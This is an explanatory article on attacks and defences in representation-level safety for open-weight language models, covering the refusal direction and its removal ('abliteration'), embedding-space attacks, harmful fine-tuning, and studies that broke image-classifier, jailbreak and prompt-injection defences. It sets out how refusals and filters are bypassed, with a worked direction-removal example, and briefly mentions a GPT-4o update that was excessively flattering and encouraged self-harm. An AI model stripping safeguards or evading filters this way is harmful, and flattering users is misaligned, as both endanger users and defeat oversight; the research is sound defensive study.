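# The attack and defence cycle in representation-level safety for open-weight language models

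## Open weights, internal activations and how safety is measured

Representation-level safety research studies the numbers a language model computes internally, called activations, while most other safety work deals with the model's input and output text. Much of it uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Since 2024, researchers have published ways to switch off a model's refusals by altering its activations, training methods meant to make models resist such changes, and tests in which other researchers broke those training methods. This work has taught attackers and defenders a good deal about how refusal works inside a model. It is less clear whether it has produced protection that holds when independent testers can adapt their attacks and change the model itself.

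### What a model computes, and what refusal training changes

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software running the model adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights, or parameters, are numbers learned during training that determine how the calculation goes. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

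The calculation passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Before the first layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, known as its embedding. Each layer then reads the current list for a token, along with the lists for the tokens before it, works something out, and adds the result to the list. Leaving the other tokens aside, if $x_l$ is the list on entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what that layer computes, then

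$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so the list keeps a running total through the whole model. Researchers call it the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which change with each prompt while the weights stay the same.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and that space has directions. In 2024 researchers found that one of these largely controls whether a model refuses. It is called the refusal direction, and it is the direction in which the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests differ on average.

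Refusal training comes late in a model's development. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and at that stage it will continue almost any text. Developers then train it on examples to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This later training leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place, so an attacker rarely has to teach it anything and usually only has to stop it from refusing.

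### What an attacker can reach

Attackers with the least access can only send prompts and read the replies. They look for a wording that gets the model to answer a harmful request (a jailbreak), and they can try this on any model the public can use, hosted or downloaded.

Some hosted services, and any copy running on the attacker's own machine, also let the user write the start of the model's reply. The model continues from that text, so a cooperative opening makes it more likely to comply. The reply is already past the point where the model would normally refuse.

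An attacker who has a model's weights can use an embedding-space attack, which shifts the numerical form of the input to values that correspond to no word in any language. This can't be done through a chat window, which accepts only text, and the attacker needs the weights to work out which shifts make the model more likely to answer rather than refuse. Refusal training uses examples made of words, so it doesn't prepare the model for such inputs.

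An attacker can also edit the activations while the model runs, without changing the input. If refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream, erasing that direction at each layer prevents later layers from receiving the signal to refuse. The attacker can make this change permanent by editing the weights, which is widely called abliteration. This produces an ordinary model file that a person with no technical skill can download and use.

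Harmful fine-tuning is further training of the released model on harmful examples. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs a common set of attacks against open-weight models, cites earlier work in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. It also cites work in which harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened safeguards, which matters because many people download a model mainly to adapt it to a new job. The attack does not always require access to the weights, because some companies sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, though they can screen the training data.

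Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations after release. Hossain and colleagues also count embedding-space attacks as tampering, since these too bypass the model's ordinary input. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the work onerous. On that view, the useful measure of a defence is how much data, computing and skill it takes to defeat it.

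### Why a hosted model's protections do not travel with the weights

A company that runs its own model can filter requests and replies, watch for misuse, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. All of these protections depend on users reaching the model through the company's computers. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but a user who runs the model can leave the filters out.

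Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because no developer has a reliable way to stop people from running or sharing the copies they already have. At the time of writing, users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also report that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

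Hossain and colleagues group defences by whether they act while the developer trains the model, during later fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning as a repair. The last two assume that one party controls the fine-tuning, as a company does when it sells fine-tuning as a service. No single party controls it once the weights can be downloaded, so the only defences left for open-weight models are those the developer trained in before release.

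Open weights also have benefits. People can run a model privately and adapt it to their needs, and outside researchers can study it in ways a chat interface doesn't allow. For example, outsiders can hardly test a defence that acts on a model's activations without access to its weights.

### Measuring safety

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. Because there can be thousands of replies, the judge that decides what counts as an answer is usually another language model or a simple rule. A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague paragraph and a usable plan alike. The StrongREJECT score instead rates each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply is. Researchers also measure utility, meaning how well the model still does ordinary work, using benchmarks of knowledge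 and reasoning and counting how often the model needlessly refuses harmless requests.

Safety results can depend heavily on the judge, as a hypothetical example shows. A researcher uses one attack to try ten harmful requests on an ordinary model and on a version with a new defence.

| | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to ten harmful requests, under attack | 9 full answers, 1 refusal | 1 full answer, 1 refusal, 8 of gibberish |
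| Attack success rate if anything but a refusal counts | 90% | 90% |
| Attack success rate if only usable answers count | 90% | 10% |
| Average StrongREJECT score (full answer 1, otherwise 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ten ordinary requests answered well, no attack | 10 | 4 |

The third and fourth rows show that the defence works in a narrow sense, since gibberish is no help to a criminal. But the last row shows that the model has become bad at everything, and a developer could get the same safety score by shipping a broken model. The table also doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. The defence may have scrambled only the route this attack takes, in which case a different attack or a little fine-tuning could bring back fluent answers.

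An attack can also damage a model in ways that make it seem more dangerous than it is. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful-looking result without regard to utility, they got models that scored as dangerous but had lost much of the ability that would make them so. They therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. MMLU-Pro is only one benchmark, but it was a fair proxy for ordinary ability here. When its score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79–89% of cases.

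Judges also disagree with one another. Hossain and colleagues chose StrongREJECT because its evaluator agrees with human markers about as well as any available. But when tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, the rise correlated only partly with the rise on other safety benchmarks: 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for SafetyGap and 0.54 for PolicyEval, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small difference between two defences on one benchmark could easily vanish or reverse on another. Comparing defences across papers is harder still because researchers choose their own tests, and Hossain and colleagues found no standard set in the evaluations of four well-known defences.

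Averaging across attacks can also understate the risk. Suppose testers try five attacks on a defended model, each with the same ten harmful requests. Four attacks get nothing and the fifth gets all ten answered. The average attack success rate is only 20%, even though anyone who knows the fifth attack gets an answer every time. Or suppose each attack unlocks two requests, a different two each time. The average is again 20%, but an attacker who tries all five gets all ten answered. Hossain and colleagues report a worst case across all attacks alongside an average across the malicious ones. The worst case measures the risk once the best attack is widely known. The average is still a rough sign of how long an attacker who doesn't know that attack would have to search.

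Even a worst-case result covers only the attacks that testers ran. Developers usually test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and it tends to do well. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets, so it is a much better guide to what will happen after release, when attackers have read the paper and hold the weights. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain's group cites, papers proposing defences against fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred.

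Hossain and colleagues partly close that gap by searching through 40 configurations of each attack for each model. These are still existing attacks, not ones designed for the defence being tested, so the search can show that a defence fails but not that it would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How long a safeguard must last matters more as models become more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly ahead. The average lag was four months, up from three in Epoch AI's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months on a stricter test that required the open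 model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the same question about hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The strongest open model in the study was GLM-5.2, released that June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks testing particular skills, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. AISI treats the network simulation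 as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

Later estimates fall in much the same range. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability instead and found that in early December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The estimates differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but all are under a year.

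AISI describes the lag as time for defenders of computer networks to prepare, while only closed systems with working safeguards have the newest abilities. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. The first signs, in July, were that they had not yet done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. On general ability, though, Raschka's dating implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since 4 November, outscored every closed model on sale before September, including GPT-5.5. His index is not enough to tell whether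 the same is true of hacking.

Safeguards did little to slow AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the July study, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

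## Image-classifier defences from 2016 to 2020, and the same lesson in 2025

Before language models came into wide use, researchers went through a similar cycle of defences and breaks with image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "truck". In 2013 they found that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. The attackers in this research usually had the network's weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

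In the usual attack, the attacker picks a number, called the loss, that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. From the weights, the attacker can calculate how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel got slightly brighter. Together, these rates are called the gradient. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while keeping the picture close to the original. A common limit lets each pixel differ from its original value by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

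### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising early defences. The developer trains a network, records the probabilities it gives to each label, and trains a second network of the same size to reproduce them. During training, both networks divide their final scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The developer removes the constant once the second network is in use. The designers reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Two of them, Papernot and McDaniel, added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (19 July 2016) that it also stopped a faster attack that changes the picture in a single step.

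Carlini and Wagner broke the defence that same month. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of a set of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks, all of which succeeded on every distilled network tested.

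The same paper explains why the earlier attacks had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 teaches the second network to produce final scores about 100 times larger than usual. Once the developer removes the temperature, those scores turn into probabilities so extreme that the computer rounds them to exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the rest. The slopes round to zero too, so an attack that follows them cannot make progress. Carlini and Wagner instead measured the loss on the raw scores, before the conversion to probabilities, where the slopes had not been rounded to zero.

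A one-variable example shows the general problem. Suppose a classifier reads a single number $x$, and its answer is right below 0.5 and wrong from 0.5 upwards. The loss is a step:

$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The input is 0.48, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.05. A shift of 0.03, to 0.51, flips the answer. But an attack that follows the slope never moves the input, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A tester who tried only that attack would wrongly conclude that the classifier was safe.

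The attacker has easy ways round this. One is to compare the loss at the two ends of the permitted range: it is 0 at 0.43 and 1 at 0.53, so the attacker should move up. Another is to stand in a smooth curve for the step, such as

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)}}$$

which has a slope of about 4.8 at 0.48 and so points the same way. The attacker follows the smooth curve and then checks the result on the real classifier. A picture has thousands of pixels, so nobody can try every combination of shifts, but versions of both tricks work on real networks.

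### Ten detectors in 2017, nine defences in 2018

Because adversarial examples were hard to label correctly, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded them all. Against an attacker who knew the details of the defence, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than researchers had believed even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector.

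One of the ten defences trained the classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the altered digits made by attacking an ordinary classifier. But attacks on the retrained classifier itself succeeded every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The classifier had learned to recognise the output of one attack, and the attacker could treat "adversarial" as one more label to avoid.

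In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) defeated several combinations of detectors and found them little stronger than the individual detectors. Researchers have since also evaded monitors that use a language model's activations.

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed protection against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these used calculations with jumps in them, like the step above. Others added randomness, which made any single measurement of the slope unreliable, or used such long chains of calculation that the slopes shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

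One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed attacking many random versions at once as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues did it by averaging the gradients over a sample of the versions, which reduced accuracy to zero. The designers had measured 32.8% under their own strongest attack.

The paper also lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. For example, an attacker who cannot see inside the network should never do better than one who can. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is flawed and the test is weak evidence of the defence's strength.

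### Why adversarial training held up better

The other two defences in the 2018 study hid nothing, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below the accuracy its designers had claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

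$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\delta$ the change to the picture and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over pictures. The inner part is the attacker's job, finding the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer part is the developer's job, choosing weights that keep the loss low even then. In practice the developer runs a many-step attack on the current version of the network, trains on the results, and repeats throughout training.

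This explains much of why the method lasted. The network learns from attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, while a defence trained on a fixed collection of old attacks can learn to recognise only those. The slopes also stay informative, so outside testers can run a strong attack and trust the result. To check whether gradient attacks were missing much more damaging changes, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient attacks would struggle to find a worse change, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

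Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos of ten kinds of object. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own attacks. An undefended network's accuracy falls to around zero.

Training this way takes a lot of computation, and the protection is limited. Even the best of these CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled more than half of the pictures under attack. Mądry and colleagues needed much larger networks than ordinary classification requires. The computation also grows with the number of steps in the attack, according to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much as ordinary training. Athalye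 and colleagues noted that other researchers had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos with 1,000 labels. The protection is also mostly limited to the kind of change in $\mathcal{S}$, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel gets only limited protection against changes measured in some other way.

Adding a second defence could make a network less robust. One of the nine 2018 defences re-encoded pixel values in steps and combined this with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved on its own. The stepped encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had trained only against weak attacks.

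### Thirteen more in 2020

Defence papers improved their testing after this. Almost none included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this had led to better defences. It attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and cut each defended network's accuracy substantially below the claimed figure, though not always to zero. Most of the thirteen gave no real protection.

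One of them applied the idea of the step function to a full-sized network. Each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so the output jumped whenever a small change to the picture altered which values were largest. The designers intended this to make the gradient useless. They claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for their best version, which also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slopes over many randomly shifted copies of each picture and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

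Another defence gave each label its own detector, trained with adversarial training. It looked sound enough that the researchers who attacked it had expected it to survive. Its designers had tested it with an attack built specially for it, but that attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors at once, when an attacker only needs to fool one. Targeting one wrong label at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in the other.

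The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried, and they used well-known methods. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

### The same test on language models in 2025

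Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to run a similar test on language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that testing had gone backwards since the image work. Many defence papers used a fixed list of old attack prompts, or ran a standard automated attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

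The researchers tested twelve defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. A gradient attack estimated which word changes would help. A reinforcement-learning attack trained a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that came closest to working. A search attack kept a pool of promising attacks and had a language model write variations on them. Finally, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to work. For instance, they used the gradient attack only on RPO, and the human contestants attacked only defences against prompt injection.

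| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions about what the model should trust or refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96%, circuit breakers 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90–94%, PIGuard 71% |
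| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 95%; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

For most of the twelve defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each one on the benchmark from its own paper. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the same attack succeeded 76% of the time.

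OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted all the benchmark's standard attack prompts, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time. Anyone testing a new defence on that model with only the standard prompts would have recorded perfect protection even if the defence did nothing.

Some defences failed less badly than others. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. In the human contest, MELON cut the share of successful attempts against one version of that model from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would slow an attacker down but did not stop every attempt. With PromptGuard, the share of successful attempts rose on most models, so these percentages are a noisy measure of how much a defence helps.

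Human contestants and the search attack both faced 29 of the same scenarios. The contestants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search ran once. But the best single contestant who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%. In attacks on image classifiers, simple programs had far outperformed people. Nasr and colleagues therefore think language-model testing has more in common with computer security, where skilled people tailor attacks to each system.

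### What changes when the attacker has the weights

The image research limited how much an attacker could change a picture. A claim of 46% accuracy applied only to attacks that changed no pixel by more than a stated amount, and anyone could test it. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat in a picture with a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A person writing a jailbreak has no such limit on wording. An attacker with open weights has even more freedom, and can also use embedding-space attacks, edits to activations and harmful fine-tuning.

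This weakens the case for carrying adversarial training over to open-weight language models unchanged. A developer can train against the worst changes within a chosen set of changes to a model's activations or weights, but an attacker can make a change outside that set. Image classifiers had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of change, and an attacker with the weights has many more kinds to choose from.

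An attacker who alters a language model does face a different constraint, because the model has to remain useful. An image attacker wants only a wrong label, which takes no skill from the classifier, while someone seeking harmful help needs a competent answer. A cap on lost ability, like the one Hossain and colleagues set, is looser than a limit on pixel changes because it restricts only how capable the final model must be, not how the attacker changes it.

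Open weights also take away an advantage that text gives defenders. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on prompts unreliable because words are discrete, so an attacker can't make the small, smooth adjustments that work well on pixels. An attacker with the weights can make such adjustments to the embeddings instead, so the methods from the image research apply much more directly. The twelve results from Nasr and colleagues came almost entirely from attacks that changed only text, so they probably understate what someone with the weights could do.

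Researchers also disagree about how much credit a defence should get for slowing attackers down. Athalye and colleagues held that a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues give little credit to a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips, but Casper and colleagues judge a defence for open weights by how much effort it adds for attackers. That standard is demanding because someone who removes a model's safeguards needs to do so only once and can then share the altered copy, whereas an image attacker has to alter each new picture. A defence that adds a week of work therefore delays the first person but not those who download the altered copy.

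## The discovery of a refusal direction in 2024

In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which identified a single refusal direction in each of 13 chat models. Erasing this direction prevented refusal and barely affected the models' other abilities, while adding it caused refusal.

### How the researchers defined the direction

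For each model, the researchers collected 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activations at every layer just before the model began its reply. Averaging over many requests cancels out most of what is particular to each one, such as its topic and wording. What remains when one average is subtracted from the other is mostly what separates the two groups. For layer $l$, the difference in means is

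$$\mathbf{r}_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} \mathbf{x}_l(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \mathbf{x}_l(p)$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $S$ the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{x}_l(p)$ the model's activations at that layer for request $p$. This gives many candidate directions per model. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's behaviour least on harmless ones.

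In a simplified model whose activations are only two numbers long, two harmful requests might produce (5, 6) and (7, 4), and two harmless ones (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), and their difference is $\mathbf{r}$ = (4, 3). Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length, 5, gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying a request's activations by the matching numbers in $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and adding the results gives how far the activations extend along that arrow. For (7, 4), this is 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.0.

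| Request | Activations | Amount along the direction | Activations after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 6) | 7.6 | (−1.08, 1.44) |
| Harmful B | (7, 4) | 8.0 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Harmless A | (1, 3) | 2.6 | (−1.08, 1.44) |
| Harmless B | (3, 1) | 3.0 | (0.6, −0.8) |

If a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the amount is above 5, this model sorts all four requests correctly. Direction removal subtracts the amount along the arrow from the activations:

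$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Each harmful request then lands on the same point as a harmless one, so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ instead moves harmless request B from (3, 1) to (7, 4), and the model refuses it. In a real model, removing $\mathbf{r}$ leaves thousands of other dimensions unchanged, so later layers still receive the details of the request and the model can answer it.

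### Removing and adding the direction

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and disinformation.

They scored each reply in two ways. One checked for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The other used Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, because a reply can be harmless without containing a refusal. For example, one edited model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a harmless mixture of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt.

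Without the edit, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe from 97% to 15%. The edited model could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the edit did not simply block the usual refusal wording.

The researchers then added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

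Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because models rarely refused without it and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. These tests do not show that it is the only direction with this effect.

Results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, were more mixed. The researchers made the edit permanent in the weights and tested each model on 159 harmful requests, with and without its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

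| Edited model | Attack success rate with system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but giving the same prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its attack success rate only to 75.5%. Llama 2 seems to follow such instructions more closely even after the edit. A system prompt offers little protection for open-weight models, because anyone running the model can leave it out.

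### The effect on general ability

On average, the edited models lost less than one percentage point on standard tests other than TruthfulQA, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, falling from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

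However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a cautious answer is often the accurate one. The edit removed some of this useful caution along with the refusals. For example, one question assumes that the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons why a government might hide the truth.

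### What the finding implied about refusal training

Arditi and colleagues found the direction using harmful requests without harmful answers, so whatever the edited models wrote had to come from knowledge already in their weights. Harmful fine-tuning shows this less clearly, because the training examples might supply some of the knowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for comparison, using 243 harmful requests with answers. This removed slightly more of the model's safety, but preparing suitable answers took real effort.

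Later work tested more directly whether models keep the knowledge they refuse to share. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the questions from WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Each model saw every question twice, with and without the answer options. The models often refused the open questions but almost never refused to pick a letter. They picked the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused.

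Removing the refusal direction barely changed the models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions, so the direction encodes safety information rather than the answers. Choosing an option is easier than writing a full answer, however, so the result shows that some hazardous knowledge remains but not how usable it is.

Arditi and colleagues also compared four chat models with their base models, the versions that existed before developers trained them to follow instructions and refuse. Harmful requests activated the refusal direction in the base models too, so refusal training had not created it from nothing. They explain this by proposing that safety training connected an existing signal to refusal. If so, safety training added fairly little, which helps explain why such a small edit can undo it.

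The paper that identified the refusal direction in 2024 left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like harm or danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the end of the user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

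To check that the two signals had different effects, the researchers appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no.

Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely intact, but the signal no longer led them to refuse. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that performed about as well as a dedicated safety filter. Like other filters, the detector offers no protection once a user has the weights.

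### One direction or many

The main objection to the 2024 paper concerns the word "single" in its title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for any direction that stopped refusal when removed, caused it when added, and otherwise left harmless replies unchanged.

They found whole families of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic ones in amounts of zero or more. In two dimensions, for example, mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives every arrow that points up, right or somewhere in between. They found cones built from up to five basic directions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As a cone's dimension increased, its weakest directions became less effective, and did so faster in smaller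 models.

A cone on its own does not show that a model has several separate refusal mechanisms, because many directions could feed the same one. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent either. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. So they used a stricter test, looking for pairs in which removing either direction left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

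The search found several directions that passed its test. Each new one was generally less effective than the last, but in the small model Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce this increase. This is the best evidence for separate mechanisms, though the combined test covered only that model. The search also used the same target replies each time, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

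Their method also reduced truthfulness less. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA with no edit, 56.7% when edited using a direction found by gradients, and 52.8% when edited using the difference in means. Some of the harm to truthfulness in the 2024 experiments may therefore have come from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models refuse in the same way for different reasons. They computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as human. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

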